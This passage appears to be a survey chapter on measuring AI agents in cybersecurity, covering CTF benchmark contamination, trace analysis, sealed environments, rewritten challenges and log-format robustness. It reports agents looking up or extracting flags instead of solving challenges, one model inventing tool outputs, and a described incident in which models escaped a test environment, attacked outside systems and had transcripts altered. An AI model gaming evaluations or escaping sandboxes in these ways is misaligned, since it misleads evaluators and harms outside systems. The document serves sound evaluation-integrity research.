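Live challenges also stop being new as soon as competitors publish their solutions, so nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions. Some designers commission original challenges instead. Peng and colleagues used one such set from the security company XBOW. Its files also contain canary strings, standard markers meant to keep them out of training data, which work only if developers look for them.

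### Answers found during the run

An agent with internet access can find answers that were never in its training data. When Lee and colleagues added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Human competitors also look up techniques, so searching is not in itself cheating, but the logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions to the same challenge. In 63 the agent looked for the flag itself, and in 8 for a walkthrough. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. The higher success rate amounts to 62 more solved challenges across the three models, so copying could account for nearly all of the increase, although the agents might have solved some of those challenges anyway.

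The harness encouraged this behaviour by telling the agent to begin with a web search and giving an example plan that suggested researching "techniques and solutions". Hamin and Edelman searched logs at CAISI for *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* and found that copying was much rarer there. Agents had solved *Cybench* challenges by looking up answers in at least 0.3% of runs. According to CAISI, all the successful cases involved o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newer and more capable models in the sample, so the rate may rise as agents improve.

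### Reading the trace to see where a flag came from

The trace of a run records what the agent did and saw. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used traces to decide whether agents had earned their flags. They tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in the D-CIPHER harness. The 240 challenges came from four benchmarks, including *Cybench* and InterCode CTF.

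Their software, CTF-Abacus, first puts all the actions and results of a run in order of time. A language-model judge labels each action with a technique and a stage of the attack, and identifies the first action that really exploits the target. The software then finds where the flag first appeared and sorts the run accordingly:

- If the target revealed the flag after a real exploit, the solve is earned.
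- If the target revealed the flag without one, the challenge exposed its own answer.
- If the flag came from an outside source, the agent looked it up.
- If the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decide whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

A Claude model and a GPT model each judged every run, so that either judge's bias toward its own model family would be noticed. Security researchers then re-examined 92 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was earned, and with 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without an exploit.

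The agents recovered 1,056 flags. An executed attack supported 72.9% of them, and the model worked out another 10.9% through reasoning that the reviewers accepted. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) had neither kind of support. The challenges had exposed 151 of these. Only 17 involved memory or an outside source, and the reviewers attributed nine of those to memory.

Outright recall thus explains less than 1% of the flags in this study. This is a lower bound on the influence of training data. If a model remembers the method from a walkthrough and carries it out on the target, the solve still counts as earned because the trace contains an exploit followed by a flag.

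Older tests found more evidence of remembered answers. Peng and colleagues cite EnIGMA, which reported a problem mainly in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model would write a command and then invent the output, sometimes including the flag, without waiting for the environment to respond. This happened in 38.4% of its runs on InterCode CTF, and the solution leakage rate was 14.1%.

Two of the traces that Milner and colleagues describe also show how a remembered or copied answer can hide a broken test. In an InterCode run, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it found a walkthrough containing the flag in the organisers' public repository. The scoring program recorded both runs as successes, although neither agent had been able to attack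 anything.

Counting only flags with an executed attack behind them lowered every model's score by between 17.4% and 22.6%. Although the reductions were similar, they changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. The reductions differed more between benchmarks, with unsupported flags making up 8.6% of those recovered on CTFTiny, a small CTF set, and 31.0% on *Cybench*. An evaluator who finds many exposed flags should therefore suspect a problem with the challenges before suspecting one with the model.

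The strict criterion, which counts only executed attacks, can be unfair to an agent that solves a challenge by reasoning alone. On one reverse-engineering challenge, all six models worked out the flag by valid reasoning without running the intended attack, so they would all score zero. Reporting such flags separately, as Milner and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Simpler checks are less reliable. One detector finds the flag's first appearance and uses keywords to classify the command that produced it. It raised the alarm on 28.2% of the execution-backed flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an audit that looks for flags submitted before the agent did any real work or without support in earlier output. The audit generally found no such pattern, and the paper notes that successful runs typically used hundreds of thousands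 of tokens, far more than immediate recall would need. But an agent can still rely on recall in a long run, as DeepSeek did when it fell back on memory after several failed attempts to download the file.

Reading every transcript by hand is practical only for small evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes language-model reviewers that score each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. AISI has people review the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations.

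### Sealing the test environment

Sealing a benchmark means blocking the ways an agent could reach the answers during a run. *VEX-BENCH*, by Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), is a good example because its tasks use public software. Each of its 75 cases pairs a real project with a known vulnerability in an outside package the project uses. The agent has to decide whether the vulnerability affects the project and, if it does not, give the reason.

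The agent works in an isolated container, and the correct labels stay outside it. Shi and colleagues also removed the project's version history, which could show how the maintainers later dealt with the vulnerability, so the agent sees only a snapshot of the files. It still has web access, because looking up the vulnerability is part of the task. To keep the answers off the web, the researchers had security experts write new labels instead of taking them from existing sources.

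They then checked whether the models could have learned the answers in training. Each case comes from a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. They read all 75 pull requests and found that only three discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable and none contained the benchmark's label. They also gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 the beginnings of 19 pull requests and asked for the rest. One of the 38 completions had an exact ten-token match, because it repeated a title already in the prompt. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized those pages word for word, but weaker evidence that they don't remember the general facts of a case.

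The protection also has to be renewed, because the paper links to a public repository of code and data. Anyone who repeats the test with an agent that has web access should first check whether the agent could reach the labels there.

An agent without internet access can still find an answer left inside the environment. CAISI discovered that agents had found a *Cybench* solution accidentally included in a configuration file. Evaluators can look for such leaks by searching every file and log the agent can read for the known answer. This works well for flags, which are long and distinctive. Agents in CAISI's tests often tried to guess *Cybench* flags but never succeeded. The yes-or-no question in *VEX-BENCH* is much easier to guess because 70.7% of its projects are unaffected. Asking for the reason as well makes a lucky answer less likely.

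A capable agent may also escape its test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped and attacked outside systems. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. The evaluator therefore needs a record of network traffic that the agent cannot change, because a trace from inside a breached environment cannot prove that the agent stayed there.

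Readers of a benchmark score need to know how well the test kept answers from the agent. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) proposes reporting the agent's prompts and tools, how much of the network it could reach, where the source code came from, and how the evaluators cleaned it. The paper also found that the same model's pass rates varied with the benchmark's configuration. Remembered answers may have raised the scores, but they do not explain those differences.

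### Rewriting a challenge without changing its solution

Sealing cannot remove what a model learned in training. An evaluator can instead change the challenge so that remembered details are less useful. Some researchers generate new challenges with programs, often to train agents. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrite existing challenges, which has the advantage of keeping the underlying weakness the same. In the five-part tuple, the rewriting changes the observations $O$, here the source code, and keeps the attack intent $A$ fixed.

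Their tool, Evolve-CTF, takes a challenge written in Python and produces a family of versions that behave identically. The simplest transformation, $R$, renames variables, functions and classes, using programming terms or random strings from several languages. Here is a harmless function before and after renaming:

```python
def add_tax(price, rate):
    return price * (1 + rate)

def queue_node(kelime, x7):
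    return kelime * (1 + x7)
```

Both functions give the same result for the same numbers, but the second offers no clue that it has to do with tax.

Four other transformations insert material that doesn't change the result: loops ($T_1$), conditional statements and error-handling blocks ($T_2$), unused functions ($T_3$) and comments ($T_4$). An inserted loop might begin with `while len(str(price)) < 0:`. It never runs because no text has a negative length, but a reader has to notice that. $T_5$ combines all four but uses fewer of each, so the program is about as long as it would be with only one kind. Finally, $O$ (for obfuscation, unrelated to the observations $O$) passes the code through PyObfuscator, an existing tool that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the program.

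The code can have no insertions, one of the four kinds, or all four together. Each of these six options comes with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation, which gives $6 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ versions, including the original. Evolve-CTF uses the challenge's "golden solution", a reference program that recovers the flag, to check that each version is still solvable. This check proves that a solution exists but does not show that the version is as easy as the original.

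Honarvar and colleagues built 16 families, 2 from *Cybench* and 14 from InterCode CTF. They tested nine models, four of them also at a high reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration ran five times on each version, with up to three flag submissions and 200,000 tokens per run. Every score in the table is therefore the success rate over $16 \times 13 \times 5 = 1{,}040$ runs.

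| Inserted material | Original names | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments ($T_4$) | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditionals ($T_2$) | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions ($T_3$) | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops ($T_1$) | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four ($T_5$) | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

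### What the losses mean

Renaming alone lowered the agents' scores by only 0.7 percentage points. The drop should have been far larger if they had been recognising these challenges by the names in the code. Renaming had more effect in cluttered code, lowering scores by 7.3 points in programs with inserted loops and 8.3 points in programs with all four kinds of insertion, although in the second case the error bars with and without renaming overlap slightly. A likely reason is that meaningful names help an agent tell the real code from the padding, which is a legitimate use of names and doesn't depend on remembering the challenge.

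The renaming result does not rule out that agents had memorized the flags. Every version behaves like the original, so the flag stays the same, and an agent that knew it could submit it whatever the code looked like. The obfuscated versions provide some evidence that agents had not memorized most of the flags. In three of the 16 families, the agent only has to run the supplied script to get the flag, and obfuscation does not prevent that. If agents always solve those three, they contribute almost 19 points to the average of 28.4%, and the success rate on the other 13 families is only about 12%. Agents that had memorized most of the flags should have done much better, unless they needed readable code to recall them.

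Together, the insertions lowered scores by 34.0 points, about twice the 17.1-point sum of their separate effects (9.5 for loops, 2.9 for conditionals, 3.7 for functions and 1.0 for comments). The drop was larger even though the program was no longer than with a single kind of insertion. The agents also made nearly twice as many tool calls, 8,776 compared with 4,440 on the originals, and used text searches much more to find the relevant lines.

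It is tempting to conclude that the agents understood a third fewer of the challenges, but 97.9% of all failures in the study came from reaching the token limit. Only 1.1% came from submitting three wrong flags. Let $N_v$ be the number of tokens an agent would need to solve version $v$, with $N_v = \infty$ if it would never succeed. Its success rate with a budget of $B$ tokens is then

$$S_v(B) = P(N_v \le B).$$

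A rewrite can lower this score by making the challenge impossible for the agent or by making it take longer to solve. A test with one value of $B$ cannot distinguish the two. In one run on an obfuscated challenge, a DeepSeek model quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. The script had a syntax error, and the model spent much of its budget on other approaches before it wrote a correct one. It then ran out of tokens, so the run scored zero although the model had evidently unpacked the code.

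Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that a larger token budget might turn some failures into successes, but they maintain that the rewritten challenges would still take much more effort to solve, which adds to the token bill. An evaluator could repeat the runs with 400,000 and 800,000 tokens to find out how much ability the agents lack. If scores on the rewritten challenges rose to match those on the originals, the limited budget would explain most of the losses. If they levelled off well below, the agents would probably be unable to solve the rest.

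Even with a large budget, an agent may score lower on obfuscated code because it has to unpack the program before it can begin on the original problem, and unpacking is a separate skill. A drop from 98.0% to 28.4% therefore does not measure the share of the original score that came from memory.

### Why easy challenges are a weak test of memory

Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that models could already solve, because a rewrite cannot lower a score that is already zero. Of the 18 *Cybench* challenges with a Python solution, the models they used for selection could reliably solve only two. The 98.0% score on the original versions therefore results from this selection and does not measure the agents' general ability at CTF challenges. The experiment measures how much of the agents' success on these challenges remains after a rewrite.

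The selection also affects how well the test can detect reliance on memory, because an agent that can solve an easy challenge from scratch will succeed after a rewrite even if it had relied on memory before. *Reveree* (2026) found signs of this in reverse-engineering challenges, where the agent must work out what a program does. Models could recall some flags from picoCTF, the high-school competition behind InterCode CTF, from the descriptions alone. Yet renaming those challenges or paraphrasing their descriptions changed no model's solve rate by more than 5 points. Fourteen of the 16 Evolve-CTF families come from the same competition, so their stable results under renaming don't rule out that agents remembered a good deal about them but could solve them anyway.

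On challenges from NYU CTF Bench, the same light changes lowered solve rates by 7.7 to 30.0 points, depending on the model. Some of that drop would have happened without the changes, because *Reveree* scored each model only on challenges it had solved the first time, and models would have failed some of those by chance on a second run. An evaluator who uses this method should also rerun the unchanged challenges as a control and subtract the drop in that run from the drop on the changed ones.

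Researchers have begun to rewrite real software as well. *RustMizan* (2026) rewrites vulnerable Rust programs without changing their behaviour, and keeps the traces so that evaluators can see whether a model recalls a vulnerability's catalogue number. *PatchBench* (2026) moves an old vulnerability into the newest suitable version of the same project, then alters the surrounding code so that the developers' original patch no longer fixes it and an agent that reproduces that patch from memory will fail.

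CTF benchmark designers could do the same by putting a new flag in every rewritten challenge. An agent that submitted the old flag would then get no credit, and the evaluator would have direct evidence that the agent had remembered the answer or looked it up.

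## Changing the log format while the attack stays the same

Rewriting a challenge's source code tests how much an offensive agent relies on familiar details. An evaluator can test a defensive agent in a similar way by rewriting the logs while keeping the attacker's actions the same.

Security teams usually search their logs through a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers records from many machines. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) explains that these platforms use a separate parser for each log source to extract certain fields into a fixed schema, which analysts then search in the platform's own query language. Two companies that suffer the same intrusion may therefore hold very different records of it.

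Log records can differ in vocabulary or structure. Changing the vocabulary renames the fields but leaves each record whole, while changing the structure splits one record into several or merges several into one, so the agent may have to reassemble facts that used to arrive together. *ARENA*, Barbieri and colleagues' design for testing cyber defenders, includes an experiment with both kinds of change.

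### ARENA's four layers

*ARENA* divides an evaluation into four software layers that an evaluator can change separately. All four save versioned files to a shared store, so someone can replay a run and see what changed between two results.

The attacker emulation layer extracts the attacker's behaviour from a published description of a campaign, fills in the addresses, passwords and file paths of a particular network, and compiles a plan that an attack-automation tool can run. Because the behaviour is separate from these details, "move to another machine through a shared folder" can be the same step on Windows and on Linux.

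The environment generator separates what the campaign requires from what the evaluator may choose. A ransomware campaign might need Windows domain services, for example, but work with any log collector or network layout. The generator can vary the free choices to produce several networks that suit the same campaign.

The agent runtime gives the defender a limited slice of telemetry in each cycle of its investigation and requires a report with fixed fields. It checks that every machine or process named in the report appears in that slice before allowing any action. This is stricter than Barbieri and colleagues' PocketAgents trials, where the software checked grounding only after the run.

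Finally, the policy verifier checks whether the agent's plan breaks a rule. It is an ordinary program, so its verdict does not depend on a language model. The researchers tested the prototype's only rule, that evidence must be collected before isolation, on three plans. The verifier accepted isolating a production machine after evidence collection, rejected isolating it immediately, and accepted immediately isolating a workstation, which the rule does not cover.

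### Failure labels and their order

*ARENA* has four labels for what went wrong in a run:

- Schema failure (SF): the agent's report does not have the required form. The name is confusing in this context, because it refers to the schema of the report and has nothing to do with the telemetry schema.
- Grounding failure (GF): the report names something that the agent's evidence does not support, or blames the wrong process or host.
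- Budget exhaustion (BE): the agent used more queries or tokens than its run budget allowed.
- Policy violation (PV): the plan breaks a rule.

An agent could not have named the right process if it was missing from the slice of telemetry the agent received. *ARENA* compares the slice with the full record and labels such a case a "windowing limitation", which does not count against the agent.

A run can fail several checks at once. *ARENA* records every failure and uses the first one in the order SF, GF, BE, PV as the primary label, because an earlier failure can make later checks meaningless. For instance, the verifier cannot check whether an unreadable plan obeys the rules.

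A fixed order makes the labels reproducible, but the primary label may not be the cause of the failure. Suppose an agent uses nearly all its tokens on searching and has too few left to finish its report. Its primary label will be schema failure, although it needed a larger budget or a better search. Evaluators should therefore publish all the labels for each run. They also need the detection score, because no label covers an agent that misses the attack and submits a valid report within budget.

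### One ransomware attack in three formats

The experiment uses 11 events. Five belong to a ransomware attack: a phishing email, a PowerShell script, a search through files, a move to another machine over Windows file sharing, and contact with the attacker's controller. Three are unrelated background events. The other three are legitimate uses of PowerShell, file search and file sharing, which trigger the same detection rules as the attacker's actions.

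A program then writes this list in three formats. Elastic's schema puts everything about an event in one nested record. Splunk's puts it in one flat record with different field names. The third format puts a process and its network connection in separate rows, following osquery, a tool that presents information about a machine as database tables.

Here is an invented example of a process contacting an outside address. In a nested format, the record might be:

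```json
{
  "host": "ws-04",
  "process": { "pid": 412, "name": "sync.exe" },
  "destination": { "ip": "203.0.113.9", "port": 443 }
}
```

In a relational format, the same event becomes a row in a table of processes and a row in a table of connections:

| host | pid | name |
|---|---|---|
| ws-04 | 412 | sync.exe |

| host | pid | remote address | remote port |
|---|---|---|---|
| ws-04 | 412 | 203.0.113.9 | 443 |

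Suppose a detection rule reacts to the outside address. In the nested format, the record that triggers the rule also names `sync.exe`. In the relational format, the connection row that triggers it identifies the process only as 412, so the agent has to look up 412 in the other table to find the program. An agent that reads each row in isolation learns that something on `ws-04` contacted a suspicious address, but not which program to stop.

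Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents, both fixed programs without a language model. The "reference" agent blames whatever process appears in the record that triggered the rule. The "correlation" agent can also use the identifier to link a process to its connection.

Let $M$ be the set of malicious events, $M_D$ the ones the agent detects, and $M_G$ the detected ones for which it also identifies the right process (or the right host, if no process is involved). Then

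$$\text{detection} = \frac{|M_D|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{grounding} = \frac{|M_G|}{|M|}.$$

Grounding can never be higher than detection. Precision is the share of flagged events that are really malicious.

| Agent | Format | Detection | Precision | Grounding | Grounding failures | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Elastic | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | No |
| Reference | Splunk | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | No |
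| Reference | osquery | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2 | Yes |
| Correlation | Elastic | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | No |
| Correlation | Splunk | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | No |
| Correlation | osquery | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |

Both agents flag all five malicious events and the three legitimate lookalikes, so their precision is 5/8 in every format. On osquery, the reference agent still detects the move to another machine and the contact with the controller, but it no longer identifies the process behind either, so its grounding is 3/5. A benchmark that scored only detection would have given the two agents equal scores in all three formats.

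### What the controls rule out

Barbieri and colleagues checked whether the osquery format left out information that the reference agent needed. They used an oracle, a reference solution that grounds every malicious event correctly if the evidence is there, and it succeeded in all three formats. The correlation agent's perfect score also suggests that the osquery format kept the necessary information, because that agent worked from the same osquery rows.

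Another possibility is that the lookalikes confused the agent. The researchers repeated the three lookalikes 0, 1, 2 and 4 times. With $k$ copies of each, the agents' precision is

$$\frac{5}{5 + 3k},$$

which gives 1.00, 0.62, 0.45 and 0.29. The reference agent's loss of grounding on osquery stayed at exactly 0.40 throughout, so false alarms did not cause it.

Grounding was the same when the researchers set the limit at 8, 11 and 16 record reads, so the agent would have lost the two processes even with enough budget. Osquery needs 16 rows for the 11 events and exceeds the first two limits, while the other formats exceed only the first. However, the agents still detected everything with a limit of 8, which is fewer than the number of events. The limit evidently flags an overrun without stopping the agent, so this test does not measure the effect of a hard cut-off.

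The most direct evidence comes from comparing the two agents, which differ only in their ability to join rows. Adding that ability recovers all of the lost performance.

### A single run with Claude Opus 4.8

Barbieri and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same events. It scored 1.00 for both detection and grounding on Elastic and Splunk. On osquery, both scores fell to 0.20, and the run went over budget.

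Opus fails differently from the reference agent. Grounding equals detection multiplied by the share of detected events that the agent grounds correctly. On osquery, the reference agent scored $1.00 \times 0.60$ because it noticed every malicious event but lost the processes for two of them. Opus scored $0.20 \times 1.00$ because it reported only one malicious event, which it grounded correctly.

Failing to join the rows could still be the cause, if Opus left out events whose process it could not identify. Opus may instead have stopped reading too early, misunderstood the tables, or referred to events in a way that the scoring program did not recognise. The budget label does not show which explanation is right, because both fixed programs went over the same budget and still detected everything.

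The result may also have been due to chance. In the PocketAgents trials, Barbieri and colleagues ran each combination of model and task three times against the same attack, and the outcome varied between runs in two of the six combinations. The five events in one run are not independent tests either, since a model that misreads the tables once could miss several events. Barbieri and colleagues present the Opus run only as a check that their software can evaluate a real language model.

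To find the cause, an evaluator would have to run the model many times in each format and change one thing at a time. One variant could raise the limit from 11 reads to 16. Another could supply the osquery rows already joined, and a third could leave them split but tell the model to match process identifiers. If joined rows restored the score and a higher read limit did not, the structure of the logs would be the likely cause. If the instruction alone restored it, the model could join the rows but did not do so without being told.

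### How far the result reaches

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that testing an agent on one telemetry format overstates its competence in deployment. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. They built the reference agent without the ability to join rows, so anyone who had read its code could have predicted that it would fail when the format split them. Using an agent with a known weakness is a sensible way to validate a test, but a buyer cannot learn from it whether real security agents have the same weakness.

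The size of the loss is also specific to this campaign. If $c$ of $n$ malicious events require a join, an agent that cannot join rows but does everything else correctly has a grounding score of $1 - c/n$, which here is $1 - 2/5 = 0.60$. In a campaign with 20 malicious events, two of which required a join, the same agent would score 0.90. Estimating the typical loss would take more campaigns, because repeating the experiment with fixed programs gives the same result every time.

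The perfect scores on Splunk are weak evidence of how an agent would handle unfamiliar field names without preparation, because a fixed program can cope with renamed fields only if its author has given it some way to find them. The Opus run is more relevant, but it is only one run, and the model's training data may well have included both Elastic's and Splunk's schemas.

Joining rows is harder in real logs too. Operating systems reuse process identifiers, so an agent has to match the host and time as well as the identifier. When a log has thousands of rows, the agent may also have to search for the matching one.

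The three formats recorded the same underlying events, so only the agents' observations varied, although Barbieri and colleagues describe the formats as three systems under test. The agents' actions could not affect the attacker. The experiment therefore did not test whether an agent transfers to another network or can contain an attack in progress.

They also specify a more extreme case, in which an agent defends the control software of a mobile-phone network against a rogue application. The agent would receive radio measurements instead of host logs, and average performance could look normal while one protected user's service failed. Nobody has run this test yet. The attack also differs from the ransomware campaign, so comparing an agent's scores on the two would not isolate the effect of changing the observations. The test's planned variants would be more informative because they keep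 the rogue application and change things such as how complete the telemetry is.

### When a real format loses evidence

*ARENA*'s oracle confirms that its three formats contain the evidence needed for grounding, but evaluators who convert real logs cannot assume that the converted logs do. In *Beyond Collection*, Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) carried out 50 attacks on vulnerable Linux services and recorded each in raw form and in three standard schemas. They counted how many of the 743 clues in the raw logs remained after conversion. A language model identified the clues, and the researchers corrected its reports by hand.

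Splunk's schema kept 63% of the clues, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework 58%, and Elastic's 57%. These figures cover only the fields that each standard requires. Each schema can hold more with optional fields, which could close the gap between them.

Many of the 743 clues were weak, such as an unusually large data transfer. On strong evidence, the three schemas performed identically, each preserving clear signs of all three attack phases (breaking in, running code and contacting a controller) in only 10 of the 50 cases. One reason is that none of the schemas requires logging the body of a web request, where many of the attacks were hidden.

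An evaluator who uses logs converted in this way should therefore run an oracle on every format and compare agents only on the events that the oracle can ground in all of them. The same problem arises when whole log sources are missing. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies which sources are missing.

### Language models given the same events in two forms

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five language models the same Linux activity in two forms. One was the raw audit log, in which a single action may take up several lines that share a serial number. The other was a list of "edges", each a single line showing which process did what to which file or address, so the models had less joining of lines to do themselves.

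The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The tasks are deciding whether an alert is real, finding changes that would let an attacker keep access (persistence), and finding stolen data (exfiltration). A fourth task had only one attack available in both forms, too few for a comparison.

| Model | Alerts: edges / raw | Persistence: edges / raw | Exfiltration: edges / raw |
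|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.57 |

Llama 4 Maverick did better with edges than with raw logs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with edges on all three tasks, which suggests that joining lines was not every model's main difficulty. The best model also depended on the format. For persistence, GPT-5 mini came first with edges and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with raw logs, so a ranking based on one format alone would have been wrong for the other.

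These differences rest on very few cases. The alert task had three attacks in both forms, the persistence task had five, and the exfiltration task had four. The models are also from 2025, and they received the logs directly instead of investigating with tools.

The two forms differ in more than structure. Conversion to edges removes redundant events, and one ten-minute log shrank from 1,538 lines to 437. The models read the logs in chunks of 1,000 raw lines or 400 edges, so the two forms also divided the events differently. Without an oracle, nobody can be sure that the edges kept all the relevant details. The study is therefore good evidence that representation matters, but it does not show which aspect of the representation caused any particular loss.

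The errors changed along with the scores, and only one of the 75 false alarms on these scenarios occurred in both forms. Anand and colleagues take this as a sign that the models interpret the two forms differently. Running the same form twice would be a useful control, because some false alarms might change from run to run anyway.

Research outside security suggests that the harness also affects the result. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested automated document workflows with the same content in different file formats. The largest performance gap between formats was 56%. Comma-separated tables often did badly, but the worst format varied between workflows. A result for one harness may therefore not hold for another, even with the same pair of formats.

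### Moving between query languages

A new logging platform usually means a new query language. An agent may correctly identify what to search for and still fail because it cannot write a valid query. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, Saju and Azim (2026) had language models write queries for two platforms, IBM QRadar and Google SecOps. Nearly all the queries needed manual changes before they would run. When the researchers supplied the permitted syntax, official documentation and similar past queries, 88% ran unchanged. A low score on a new platform may therefore reflect missing documentation in the harness more than a lack of security skill.

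A query can run without errors and still detect the wrong activity. *ARuleCon* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used language models to convert detection rules between the languages of five platforms, in 1,492 source-and-target pairs. In one example, the original rule raises an alert when a single address has more than five failed logins. A model converted it into a valid rule that counted failed logins from all addresses together. Six people at different addresses who each mistyped a password once would set off the new rule but not the original.

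Here too, structure causes more trouble than vocabulary. The model in this example used the right names for a failed login and a count, but it did not connect each failure to its address. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with QRadar rules that look for repeated failures within a period of time. The models sometimes reduced these rules to a check on single events. In *RulePilot* (2025), an agent converted rules from Microsoft's query language to Splunk's. The converted rules that count or list events retrieved exactly the right logs, while those that join several sources had an F1 score of 0.919. With only ten rules of each type, however, one or two bad conversions could account for the difference.

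To catch such errors, Xu and colleagues generate artificial logs, simulate the original and converted rules on them, and compare the results. An evaluator can check an agent's queries in the same way. If a query runs but returns different events from a correct one, the agent has written valid syntax for the new format but lost part of the meaning.

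## Removing log sources and following the same attack actions

Organisations differ in which logs they keep as well as in how they format them. One company may watch its computers closely but record little network traffic, while another deletes its firewall logs after a few days. If an agent investigates the same intrusion in both places and does worse in one, it may have searched badly there, or the evidence may have been missing. Wang and colleagues designed *APTInvestBench* to separate these explanations. They identify which of the attacker's actions can still be proved from the remaining logs, and compare an agent's results only on actions provable in both conditions.

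### One intrusion, seven sets of logs

Advanced persistent threats (APTs) are skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. Wang and colleagues screened 6,217 reports about such attackers and reconstructed 56 multi-step intrusions from them. A program then generated the logs each intrusion would have left, mixed with normal activity in the same simulated network. The collection holds 16.4 million records in 16 formats, and only about 6 in 10,000 belong to an attack.

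The agent starts with three leads, such as a suspicious web request, and has to find out which one comes from the intrusion and which two come from harmless activity. It searches the logs through a read-only interface and submits a report that divides the attack into stages and cites the records that support each stage. As in *ARENA*'s format experiment, only the observations vary.

There are seven conditions. The last column of the table gives the share of the attacker's actions that the logs can prove, out of the 75 actions in the main study's ten intrusions.

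| Condition | Records the agent can search | Provable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Records made on the computers themselves | 85.3% |
| Network-only | Records made by network monitors | 37.3% |
| Tiered retention | 8 hours of endpoint logs, 6 of network and application logs, 4 of perimeter logs | 65.3% |
| Group sampling | Each group of related network or perimeter records stays with probability 0.5 | 94.7% |
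| Targeted suppression | Everything except records needed to prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Matched benign removal | Everything except an equal number of harmless records | 97.3% |

Some conditions do not apply to some intrusions, so the 56 intrusions yield 370 cases instead of 392. Matched benign removal is a control for targeted suppression. It removes the same number of log records but leaves the evidence for the chosen action in place.

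The main study is also limited because no action in its ten intrusions requires an agent to combine endpoint records with network records, which investigators often have to do in practice. The endpoint logs alone are enough to prove 64 of the 75 actions, and the network logs alone are enough to prove 28. Both counts include the 19 actions that can be proved from either source, so the total is $64 + 28 - 19 = 73$, the same number that can be proved from the full logs.

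### What it takes to prove an action

In a 2019 intrusion by the group APT27, a web server process called `w3wp.exe` created a file named `error2.aspx`. The record of the file's creation gives only a process identifier, so an agent has to join it with a second record to identify the program, as in *ARENA*'s osquery format. Wang and colleagues call a set of records sufficient to prove an action a witness, and any complete witness earns the agent credit. With the full logs, 70.1% of the provable actions need at least two records, and 63.4% have more than one possible witness, often because several monitors recorded the same event.

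Some witnesses also depend on timing. The rule for a machine that contacts an address at regular intervals requires at least three contacts over at least a minute, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. Three web requests with gaps of 240 and 171 seconds meet the rule because the ratio is 1.40. In another intrusion, DeepSeek V4 Pro cited three records with gaps of about 8,945 and 2,184 seconds. That ratio is 4.10, so the agent received no credit, although its searches had returned three other records with a ratio of 1.25.

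Formally, let $\mathcal{B}_q$ be the set of witnesses for action $q$. A set of records $S$ proves the action if it contains at least one of them:

$$\phi_q(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } B \subseteq S \text{ for some } B \in \mathcal{B}_q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The scoring program applies this test to the available logs, then to the records the agent's searches returned, and finally to the records cited in the stages of its report.

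### Where the evidence gets lost

Let $N$ be the number of actions in the attack, $R$ the number that the available logs can prove, $O$ the number for which the agent's searches returned a witness, and $K$ the number for which its report cited one. Then

$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{O}{R} \times \frac{K}{O}.$$

The first fraction depends only on the logs. The second measures how well the agent searches, and the third how much of the evidence it found reaches the report. Here are the figures for two models across 47 cases, where an action counts once for each condition in which it appears:

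| Model | $N$ | $R$ | $O$ | $K$ | $R/N$ | $O/R$ | $K/O$ | $K/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 340 | 278 | 210 | 134 | 81.8% | 75.5% | 63.8% | 39.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 340 | 278 | 127 | 85 | 81.8% | 45.7% | 66.9% | 25.0% |

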